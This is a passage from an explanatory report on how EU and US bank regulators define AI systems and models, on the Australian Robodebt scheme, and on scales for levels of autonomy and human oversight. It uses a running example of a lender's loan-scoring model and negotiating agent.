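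Many real systems combine coded and learned logic, as the lender's does. Suppose a software update accidentally removes the age check. A 17-year-old with no missed payments and six months in a job then asks to borrow a tenth of his yearly income. The model's sum is −3.0 − 0.05 + 0.2 = −2.85, which gives a 5.5% probability of default, and the lender approves him. The model does not use age as an input, and the past loans include nobody under 18. Tests of the model alone would still show excellent results, because every test loan went to an adult. A reviewer has to send invented applications through the whole system to catch the mistake.

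### Inference as the dividing line in EU law

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models, so software that is neither falls outside it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) splits the Act's definition of an AI system into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and has explicit or implicit objectives. It infers from its input how to produce outputs, which may be predictions, recommendations, decisions or new content. Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

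Most of these elements exclude little. All software runs on machines, and a system has enough autonomy if it produces an output by itself from data somebody typed in. Adaptiveness is optional, so the lender's model can qualify even though its parameters stay fixed. Inference is the element that separates AI from other software, and the Commission calls it a "key, indispensable condition".

The Commission uses "inference" to mean more than running a trained model, and applies the word mainly to how the system is built. Developers can use machine learning, in which the system learns from data how to produce outputs, or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

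This test excludes the age rule but includes the expert system. The Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI. People wrote all of their rules too, so human authorship can't be what separates them from the age rule. The difference must be the engine, which links rules together to reach a diagnosis that nobody wrote down for that patient.

That difference is one of degree. If a programmer at the lender writes "an applicant without a guarantor is high-risk" and then "refuse high-risk applicants who want more than €5,000", the software links two rules, and few people would call it AI. The guidelines don't settle how much linking is enough. In a later paragraph, the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the expert systems it counts as AI.

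The word "solely" matters when a system combines coded rules with a model. An age rule that runs in a separate program is outside the Act. If the same rule runs beside a model that qualifies, it is part of an AI system, and whoever oversees that system has to consider the rule too.

### Testing the exclusions

The Commission excludes four groups of software from the definition. This software may be able to infer in a narrow way, or not at all. Each group has an equivalent in lending.

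| Excluded group | An example from the Commission | A hard case in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data processing | A database query for everyone who bought a product last month | A manager's list of postcodes from which the lender refuses all applicants |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead and rates positions by a fixed formula | A scorecard that a loan officer wrote from memory |
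| Simple prediction | Always forecasting the historical average price | Giving each applicant the average default rate of her postcode |
| Improving mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation | The four-parameter default score, on one reading |

Basic data processing is the clearest group. These systems follow fixed human instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. The group also includes charts and sales dashboards that summarise data without recommending anything. Including them makes sense because a person still has to decide what to do. But the postcode list fits the description of basic data processing equally well, even though using it can lead to thousands of people being refused.

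The chess example is harder to defend. The OECD treats Deep Blue as symbolic AI. The Commission lists searching among the operations by which knowledge-based AI reasons, but a few pages later it excludes a chess program that works by searching. A developer whose system relies on search could find support for counting it as AI or for excluding it.

The Commission's exclusion for simple prediction is broader than its examples. It sounds harmless because the examples are mostly baselines, crude forecasts that analysts use to see whether a better model is worth having. But the wording covers every system whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" can achieve, and the Commission gives that performance as the reason for the exclusion. Read literally, this would exempt a large neural network that does no better than a simple average, even though that network is a greater risk to the lender's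 customers than a good one.

The passage on regression affects the lender most. The Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The wording is odd because logistic regression is a kind of model, while optimisation is how a computer finds the model's weights. According to *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, lenders commonly use these methods for consumer credit scoring. Excluding them could therefore remove from the Act many systems that would otherwise be subject to its rules for high-risk AI.

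The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) reads the passage differently in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It cites a nearby paragraph where the Commission contrasts software that improves its own computing performance with software that adjusts a decision-making model. On this reading, only the first kind is excluded, so a regression that helps decide what happens to people remains covered. Shrishak (2025), in *EU's AI Act*, makes the same argument in nearly the same words, so the two hardly count as independent opinions.

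ICCL's reading is the better one. The Commission's examples in this group are atmospheric physics and satellite bandwidth, which have little in common with decisions about borrowers. The Act also lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, which would achieve little if one of the most common ways of scoring credit didn't count as AI.

Even so, the Commission's reason for the exclusion is questionable. It accepts that these models can infer but finds that they don't go beyond basic data processing, and it suggests that many years of established use may indicate this. As ICCL notes, under recital 12, learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing, and regression learns its weights from data. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU*, calls long use "hardly a principled basis" for drawing the line. The age of a method also makes no difference to what happens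 to a refused applicant. The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025, and the July 2025 version kept the passages that ICCL criticised.

Size is no better as a dividing line. *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a single neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them and rescales the result. The lender's logistic regression does the same, so it is a network of one neuron. With two more neurons feeding into that one, the model would have 11 parameters instead of four and might give almost the same scores. It would be hard to explain to an applicant why the law protects her more from the larger model than from the smaller one.

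The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, and its guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation is final. The Commission also notes that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because the duties depend on risk. That weakens the case for excluding old methods from the definition, since a regression that forecasts ice-cream sales would face no high-risk duties even if it counted as AI.

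### What American bank supervisors call a model

Bank supervisors in the United States set a similar limit on what counts as a "model". The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories ..." to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition also covered methods whose inputs are based on expert judgement, as long as the output is a number.

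In the full text, reproduced by the agency that insures American bank deposits (FDIC, 2024), a model has three components: one delivers data and assumptions, one turns them into estimates, and one turns the estimates into useful business information. A bank's "model" in this sense therefore includes parts that Sun and colleagues would assign to the surrounding system.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced this guidance. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, a model is a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The agencies dropped "mathematical" theories and the phrase "techniques, and assumptions" from the definition. They also excluded simple arithmetic, including in spreadsheets,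 and deterministic rule-based processes (those that always give the same output for the same input) with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

A footnote leaves out generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models stay in. The lender's parts come out quite differently under the three texts:

| Part of the lender's system | EU guidelines, 2025 | US guidance, 2011 | US guidance, 2026 |
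|---|---|---|---|
| Age rule | Out, if it runs alone | Out | Out |
| Default score | Disputed | In | In, if four parameters count as "complex" |
| Scorecard written from memory | Probably out | Probably in | Doubtful |
| Negotiating agent | In | Unclear, as the text predates such agents | Out |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) interprets the narrower definition as an attempt to reduce the number of tools that banks must treat as models. It also warns that generative and agentic tools are not exempt from supervision, since a bank's ordinary risk management duties still apply to them. SR 11-7 had similarly warned that qualitative approaches outside its definition needed "a rigorous control process".

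The effect of the new boundary is uncertain because the 2026 guidance is also weaker. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, so a bank that ignores it won't face criticism for that alone. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced that the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. For now, American banks have detailed advice about testing an ordinary default score but only general principles for an agent that negotiates loans.

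### A predictable rule that did great harm

Both regimes exclude most simple written rules, and there is a reasonable argument for this, which the age rule illustrates. Anyone who can read the rule can tell what it will do before the software runs. The same case always gets the same answer, so a tester who has checked a boundary doesn't need to check it again. When somebody finds a mistake, a programmer can correct one line and fix it for everybody.

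It was also largely true of the Australian scheme later known as Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare benefits from people who had earned more than they reported. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), software took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. It then compared each share with the income the person had reported for that fortnight. Anyone who couldn't explain a gap received a demand for repayment.

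An invented example shows the fault. A man works for half the year and earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. In the other 13 he has no work, truthfully reports no income and receives A$500 of benefit a fortnight. His employer gives the tax office the whole year as his period of employment. The software computes

$$\frac{13 \times 2{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000$$

and attributes A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, including those in which he had none. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. He then appears to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and he gets a bill for A$5,850 when he owes nothing.

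The software also had many ordinary bugs. According to the royal commission's report on the scheme, quoted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when employers' names didn't match. But the invented man would have received his bill even without these bugs, and a tester who compared the code with the instruction to divide by 26 would have passed it.

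The instruction itself was wrong. The age rule applies a policy to a known fact, whereas the averaging rule estimates an unknown one, a person's income in a particular fortnight. The averaging rule therefore makes a prediction, even though no computer learned it from data, and the split between coded and learned logic hides this. It is accurate only for people whose income is steady, and many people on benefits have irregular work. The department needed to test it as it would test a learned model, by comparing the average with the real fortnightly income of people whose payslips it already had.

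The rule was also simple enough to apply to everyone with little work. Barnold Law quotes the royal commission as finding that officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It planned 866,857 reviews for three financial years alone. It also left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

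Pilots in 2015 had already shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Anyone who didn't respond had their income averaged, as did many who confirmed the yearly figure without being warned what would follow. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, gives an estimated total of A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to the same report. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* puts the number of people at 453,000. It also cites the royal commission's conclusion that the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million after refunds and other expenses. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic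 injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

One part of the argument for written rules still holds, because people could read the averaging rule and see what was wrong with it, and some did so before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the policy department while they were preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, in 2017. It concluded that there was too little admissible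 evidence to support criminal charges.

So a readable rule makes oversight easier if someone with authority reads it and acts on what they find. But readability is a poor reason for less oversight, because a predictable error in a system that sends 20,000 notices a week will reach everyone in the same position before most of them can complain.

### Whether other law is enough

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who said that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". It probably wouldn't count as one under the EU guidelines either, since the Commission lists software that calculates a population average as an example of basic data processing. SR 26-2 would probably exclude Robodebt's rule as simple arithmetic.

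Defenders of a narrow definition can reply that other laws already cover such software. Shrishak points out that anti-discrimination law and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can prohibit systems regardless of the AI Act. The same laws apply to a postcode list or an average. In Australia, the Social Security Act already required officials to use actual fortnightly income, so the averaging was unlawful even without an AI statute.

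That law eventually ended the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. That November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, according to the summary from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

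By then the scheme had run for about four years. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that a tribunal had ruled against averaging in many individual cases, but the practice continued. The Ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other bodies among the checks that failed to hinder the scheme. People were entitled to the correct benefit throughout, but each had to discover the error, find old payslips and contest their own debt.

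The remedies proposed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore apply to automated decisions in government services whether or not the software counts as AI. The commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that departments explain these systems in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the recommendations fully or in principle, though it promised only to consider the framework and the audit body.

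Publishing the rules would have helped a great deal with Robodebt, because an outside expert could have found the fault in the line that divides by 26. Publishing the four parameters of the lender's default score would help less, because an expert could use them to calculate any applicant's score but would still need the loan records to check whether the scores were accurate.

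## What autonomy means and how its levels are defined

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person's involvement or intervention. Robodebt had a great deal of autonomy, although its logic was one line of arithmetic. That calculation reached hundreds of thousands of people because software applied it with hardly any officers involved. Engineers have divided autonomy into numbered levels since the 1970s, and standards bodies, car makers and AI researchers now have their own scales. These scales are often inconsistent with each other because they measure different things.

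### Autonomy, automation, adaptiveness and capability

Automation means handing a task to a machine. In use (a) of the loan model, where the screen shows the officer "8%", the scoring is fully automated because nobody calculates anything by hand. But the system has almost no autonomy, because nothing happens to the applicant until the officer acts. A system can't have autonomy without automation, because a machine can't act alone on work that people still do themselves.

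Adaptiveness is a system's capacity to change its behaviour by learning after deployment. The European Commission treats it as separate from autonomy and notes that an adapted system may give a different result for the same input. In use (c), the lender's model approves and refuses people by itself with four parameters that never change, so it has autonomy without adaptiveness. The lender could instead refit the parameters every night on the latest repayments and show the score to an officer who makes every decision. The model would then be adaptive, and the woman's 8% might be 9% next week.

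Capability is what a system can do well. A large language model can draft a contract or write a program, but in an ordinary chatbot it does nothing until somebody types a request. A home thermostat can only switch the heating on and off, but it does so for months without anyone touching it.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) uses the thermostat to show that even the simplest machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. The paper attributes much of the confusion about autonomy to the word's two everyday senses, self-sufficiency (a person who can live independently) and self-directedness (a region that governs itself). For machines, self-sufficiency is close to capability and self-directedness is close to autonomy.

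NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Failure would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers managed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is letting a machine run freely in a situation it can't handle. The lender would make that mistake if it let its agent approve mortgages using a model trained only on small personal loans.

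*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, an agent's tools limit its agency. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. One that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

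### How little autonomy EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12 explains this as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and capabilities to operate without human intervention. That wording covers both of Bradshaw's senses of autonomy, how freely a system acts and what it can do alone.

The European Commission reads the recital as excluding only systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement. A system that needs typed inputs is therefore not excluded, as long as nobody controls its output by hand or specifies it exactly in advance.

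A pocket calculator would meet the autonomy requirement, because when someone types 8,137 × 46, it displays 374,302, a number that nobody specified. It still isn't AI, because it doesn't infer anything in the Act's sense. A crane whose arm only follows the operator's lever would not meet the autonomy requirement.

All four uses of the loan model pass too, including (a), even if the officer types in every input. A low bar is reasonable for deciding what the Act covers, because a number on a screen can still lead an officer to refuse someone a loan. But it does not distinguish a system that displays a number from an agent that lends money. The Commission calls the level of autonomy an important consideration when a provider designs human oversight, but it describes only the fully manual and fully autonomous extremes, so a provider needs another source for the levels in between.

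### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. The scale's ten levels describe how much of the operator's work a computer takes over. Writers usually print them in the slightly revised wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which runs roughly as follows.

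| Level | What the computer does | Invented example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists "approve", "refuse", "offer less" and "ask for payslips" |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Leaves only "approve" and "offer less" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Shows "approve", and the officer writes the reply |
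| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Sends the approval once the officer confirms |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Sends the approval at 5 p.m. unless the officer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Sends the approval and notifies the officer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | Sends the approval and keeps a log that officers can search |
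| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it selects the case for reporting | Notifies the officer only of approvals that it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring people | Lends money without reports or any way to intervene |

The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6, because from level 6 upwards the loan goes through if the officer does nothing. The same step separates uses (b) and (c).

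The computer does the same work at levels 7 through 9, and only the officer's knowledge of it changes. The scale therefore combines who makes the decision with whether the officer learns of it. A lender that switched off its notifications would move from level 7 to level 8 without giving the software any new power.

Use (a) does not fit properly into any level on the list. The computer offers the officer no options, as at level 1, but level 1 also means that the computer gives no help, and a default score helps the officer a great deal.

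In the same 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this problem by dividing work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and rating the automation of each separately, from low to high. The lender's software acquires information when it fetches the credit file, analyses it when it computes the 8%, decides when it compares the 8% with the threshold, and acts when it sends the answer and the money.

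In use (a), the software acquires and analyses the information, and the officer decides and acts. In (b), the software also proposes a decision and carries it out after the officer confirms it. In (c), the software performs all four functions by itself.

However, the machine also performs all four in (d), so the negotiating agent gets the same ratings as a program that can only answer yes or no. The ratings record which kinds of work the machine has taken over, but not how many different things it may do. Much of the danger from the negotiating agent comes from its ability to change the amount, the rate and the term.

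### Levels for cars and for AI in general

SAE, an association of engineers, publishes the scale that the car industry uses, known as J3016. It runs from 0 to 5:

- **Level 0.** The driver does all the sustained driving.
- **Level 1.** The car either steers or controls its speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2.** The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
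- **Level 3.** The car does all of the driving under certain conditions, such as on a motorway in dry weather. A person must be ready to take over when the car requests it.
- **Level 4.** The car does all of the driving under certain conditions and can bring itself to safety if nobody takes over.
- **Level 5.** The car can do this wherever and whenever a human driver could drive.

The steps to Levels 1 and 2 depend on how many controls the car operates. The step to Level 3 depends on who watches the road, the step to Level 4 on who deals with a failure, and the step to Level 5 on where the car can drive. As a result, a Level 4 shuttle that never leaves one car park can rank above a Level 3 car that drives itself across an entire motorway network.

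Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise a car's level, because J3016 rates sustained driving. The joint international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), notes that cars at any level may have crash avoidance features, including ones that intervene. So a Level 0 car may brake hard before the driver has noticed anything, and while braking, it acts more independently than a Level 2 car in ordinary traffic.

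ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) extends a similar scale to AI of every kind. At level 0 there is no automation, and at level 1 the system assists an operator. At level 2 some sub-functions are automatic while someone outside the system stays in control. At level 3 the system works by itself while someone stands ready to take over. At level 4 it performs parts of its mission without outside intervention, and at level 5 it performs the whole mission without it.

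ISO/IEC counts only level 6 as autonomy. A system reaches that level if it can change its own goals or its intended area of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. ISO/IEC calls every lower level heteronomous, which means governed from outside.

The lender's agent in use (d) negotiates and pays by itself, but it would not qualify because the lender set its goal. It might qualify if it could start selling insurance on its own initiative. The European Commission would attribute some autonomy even to the system that produces the score on the officer's screen in use (a). A company can therefore truthfully tell its engineers that a product has no autonomy and its lawyers that it has enough to fall under the AI Act.

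### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define each level of their scale for AI agents by what remains for the user to do. Their example is a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. The model, the tools and the computer stay the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user stays in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and works, and the agent helps on request, for example by suggesting search terms | Directs everything |
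| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both do tasks | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, hits an obstacle or reaches an action that requires consent | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

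The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is subtle because agents at both levels consult the user. Before writing the report, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it. A Level 4 agent first chooses a short document with bullet points, then asks the user to confirm that format. The user then has to think of alternatives alone or reject the proposal to see others.

Because the equipment never changes, the example supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The developer could make a strong agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one work alone on simple tasks. Feng and colleagues expect the risks of Level 5 to outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions for closed test environments and for tasks so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse.

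The definition of Level 5 requires both that the agent doesn't need its user and that the user can't change its course except by switching it off. An agent that never asks for help but accepts correction at any moment therefore fits neither Level 4 nor Level 5. That seems a serious gap, since many people would want such an agent.

### Where the loan model belongs

Sheridan and Verplank's scale and Feng and colleagues' scale put the four uses of the loan model in different orders.

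| Use | Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Shows the score | 1, for want of a better place | 1, operator |
| (b) Recommends and waits | 5 | 4, approver |
| (c) Applies the threshold and answers | 7 or 8, depending on whether it notifies staff | 5, observer, is the nearest |
| (d) Negotiates and pays | Mostly 9 | 4, approver |

Use (b) is in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which has five higher levels for computers that act without waiting for consent. It is second from the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, which has only one such level because most of its levels describe ways of working together. A manager could therefore hear the same system described as "halfway up" or "one below the maximum", depending on the scale.

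The two scales rank uses (c) and (d) in opposite orders. The agent in (d) is near the top of the ten levels because it contacts an officer only when it finds that one of its hand-over conditions applies. Those conditions also make the officer an approver, so the agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The program in (c) is closest to level 5 on that scale because it never consults anyone, even though it can only answer yes or no.

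Feng and colleagues deliberately separate agency from autonomy, so they could reply that the agent's greater power is a matter of agency. That is consistent, but the lender then has to report both the agent's agency and its autonomy. An agent that asks permission for one action in a hundred, and can spend money without asking in the other 99, deserves more concern than its Level 4 rating suggests.

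It is also unclear whose involvement counts. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. In (d) that is arguably the applicant, since she asks for the loan. She answers the agent's questions and objects to its terms, so she is something like a consultant at Level 3. The loan officer, who would have to undo a bad deal, isn't the user. The scale works for lending only if the lender first states that it is measuring its own staff's involvement.

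### Whether levels are worth keeping

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over how to define levels of autonomy. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, several organisations had told the task force how levels could guide new designs. Its members, who included retired senior officers, technologists and academics, unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems.

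In the passages that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the task force objects mainly to planners who had turned Sheridan's list into a development plan. These planners had assumed that a vehicle operates at a single level and that each level is harder to engineer than the one before. But a mission consists of many functions, some running at once, and people and computers can divide each function differently at any given time.

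The lender's agent works at three levels within one conversation. It explains the repayment terms without notifying anyone (level 8), waits for an officer's consent before it changes the amount (level 5), and passes complaints to a person (level 1). No single level describes its autonomy. An average would be misleading, because an agent that pays out money at level 9 and leaves complaints to people at level 1 would average 5, but it works very differently from a system that runs at level 5 throughout.

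Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, keeps the levels but treats them as one design choice among several. Her levels are fully manual control, help with carrying out actions, help with decisions, supervisory control, and full autonomy. The designer also chooses which functions to automate and when. For example, the lender could specify level 5 at all times for changes to the amount, and level 8 during office hours for questions about terms. This largely answers the task force's objection, but it means a single number can no longer describe the system's autonomy, which was the appeal of levels.

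Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that the levels don't form a consistent order, since it isn't always clear which of two actions is "higher". They add that a machine can be low in self-sufficiency but high in self-directedness. The reversal of (c) and (d) supports their argument.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with a task in which conditions kept changing. Performance was significantly worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the choice between options reduced the operators' workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but raised performance only slightly. The effect of automation therefore depended on which part of the work the computer took over.

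Designers wanted levels partly to predict how well people and machines would perform together, and the experiment suggests that a level's number is a poor guide to that. This doesn't refute the order of the levels, just as the fact that plants grow best at middling temperatures doesn't show that thermometers are wrong.

Specialists still disagree about how far such predictions can be corrected. David Kaber, who studies how people work with automation, questioned whether the models help designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the models in some respects and elaborating them in others could address some of Kaber's concerns. He defends a "degree of automation" that accounts for both function and level. In his model, a higher degree is beneficial while the automation works but harmful when it fails.

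Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to the same criticism, largely agree with Kaber about the evidence. They think that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and they want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to real workplaces. This is the more important point for a lender, because a laboratory task is weak evidence about a loan officer who has already seen forty recommendations that day and has people waiting.

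Sheridan has conceded part of the case. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that he said in 2018 that the levels were never intended to be "a prescription for designing automation". He also criticised the categories that NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, uses for automated vehicles as inappropriate to their context. On this account, the task force was right about the development plans, but the list is still usable as a vocabulary for describing automation. A company that announces "our system is only level 5" has therefore described its product without giving any reason to think it safe.

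The levels also describe how designers expect people to behave. If the driver of a Level 2 car reads messages for ten minutes, nobody is supervising the car, but it remains a Level 2 car. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports that consumers are often confused about what vehicle automation can do, and proposes telling them whether they are "driving" or "riding". This would be clearer for most cars, although neither word fits Level 3 well, because the person may stop watching the road but has to drive again when the car requests it.

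Similarly, use (b) is still classified as level 5 even if the officer confirms every recommendation unread. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of their own Level 4. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, so their levels depend on the design. This is practical because an inspector can examine the design before anyone uses the agent. But nobody can tell from the level how much human judgement an applicant actually received.

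Bradshaw and colleagues' criticism of levels is more convincing than their own proposal. They say levels give engineers too little guidance, but engineers can't use their two dimensions to decide which of the agent's actions should need consent either. They add that people must be able to observe, understand and predict what a machine is doing, which is sensible advice at any level.

People have kept writing new scales despite the criticism. ISO (2025) published one for earth-moving machinery that defines levels of "automation and autonomy" together and sets no requirements for the machines. *Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, proposes a preliminary scale modelled on the rules for self-driving cars, with Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as its case study. Courts and insurers may find such a scale a useful starting point, but they would still have to establish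 what the person involved could see and do when the harm occurred.

### Measuring an agent's autonomy

A developer can claim that its agent has Level 3 autonomy without anyone being able to confirm it. Most tests of agents measure capability, usually as the share of difficult tasks an agent completes. If developers can change an agent's autonomy without changing its capability, these scores can't be used to determine its level of autonomy.

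Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to fill this gap. Testers choose a pass mark and first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it passes, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a person (or another AI agent playing the user) approves or rejects its actions, as a Level 4 user would. If that isn't enough, the helper gives advice as at Level 3, and so on down the scale. The testers record all the help and assign the level at which the agent first passes.

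Suppose the lender runs 100 practice negotiations and sets the pass mark at 90 acceptable deals. The agent reaches 84 alone and 93 when an officer can reject its offers, so it is at Level 4. If the pass mark were 80, the same agent would be at Level 5. With the pass mark still at 90, the agent would also rise to Level 5 if the lender switched to a better language model and the agent reached 92 alone, even if the rules about when it must ask for consent stayed the same.

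This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Feng and colleagues say they want to measure how much involvement an agent requests, but their procedure measures how much help it needs to succeed, and an agent may need help without requesting it.

That case matters most for safety. In the 16 negotiations that went wrong, the agent may have stopped and waited for an officer or paid out a bad loan, and the procedure counts both as failures. A reckless agent that rarely asks for anything could therefore fail so often that the testers place it at Level 2, even though readers would expect a Level 2 agent to cooperate closely with a person.

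The problem would also affect the "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues want to build on such tests. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would then run its own private tests.

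A change to the agent's tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate. If the lender gave its agent access to the payment system, for example, the developer would have to apply again. This is a strength of the proposal, because giving an agent a new tool can matter more than changing its model.

Feng and colleagues also warn against relying too much on the difference between neighbouring levels. In their safety frameworks, some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. A Level 5 agent might be able to do this when a Level 4 agent can't, but the two carry similar risks if the Level 4 agent needs only one click of approval to succeed.

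Inspecting an agent's code costs less than running the agent and avoids the risks of running it. Feng and colleagues accept inspection as a preliminary check but point out that it doesn't capture how agent and user interact. How much an inspector can learn also depends on where the lender has put the agent's limits. If the payment software blocks every transfer above €10,000 until an officer confirms it, the inspector can read that rule and rely on it. If the same limit is only a sentence in the agent's prompt, the inspector can't tell from reading it whether the agent will obey.

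A better test for a certificate would check whether an output still takes effect without the person, as Baum and Laux ask. Testers could run the agent in a copy of the lender's system with every officer absent and list the offers, changes and payments that still go through. Under this test, a weak agent that pays out bad loans would count as highly autonomous, unlike a strong agent that waits for consent.

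## How greater autonomy changes human oversight

An agent that can pay out money while every officer is absent isn't necessarily dangerous. The case for giving it extra safeguards rests on three premises:

1. AI systems make errors, and some of those errors harm people.
2. When an output takes effect only after a person has acted on it, that person can stop an error in time.
3. A more autonomous system acts without waiting for that person.

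If all three hold, then other safeguards have to do the person's work as autonomy grows.

Suppose the lender answers 1,000 applications a day and the system gets 20 of them wrong. In use (b), where officers confirm each recommendation, they might catch half of the errors, so 10 wrong answers reach applicants. If the lender switches to use (c), where the software sends the answers itself, all 20 do. New safeguards would have to prevent or undo 10 errors a day to keep applicants as safe as before. But if the officers had been confirming recommendations without reading them, they weren't catching any errors, and the switch leaves applicants no worse off.

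So the second premise, that a person can stop an error, is not enough to support the conclusion, which holds only if the person does stop it. The third premise also leaves out how much damage the system could do by itself, which depends on what the lender gives it access to.

### In, on and out of the loop

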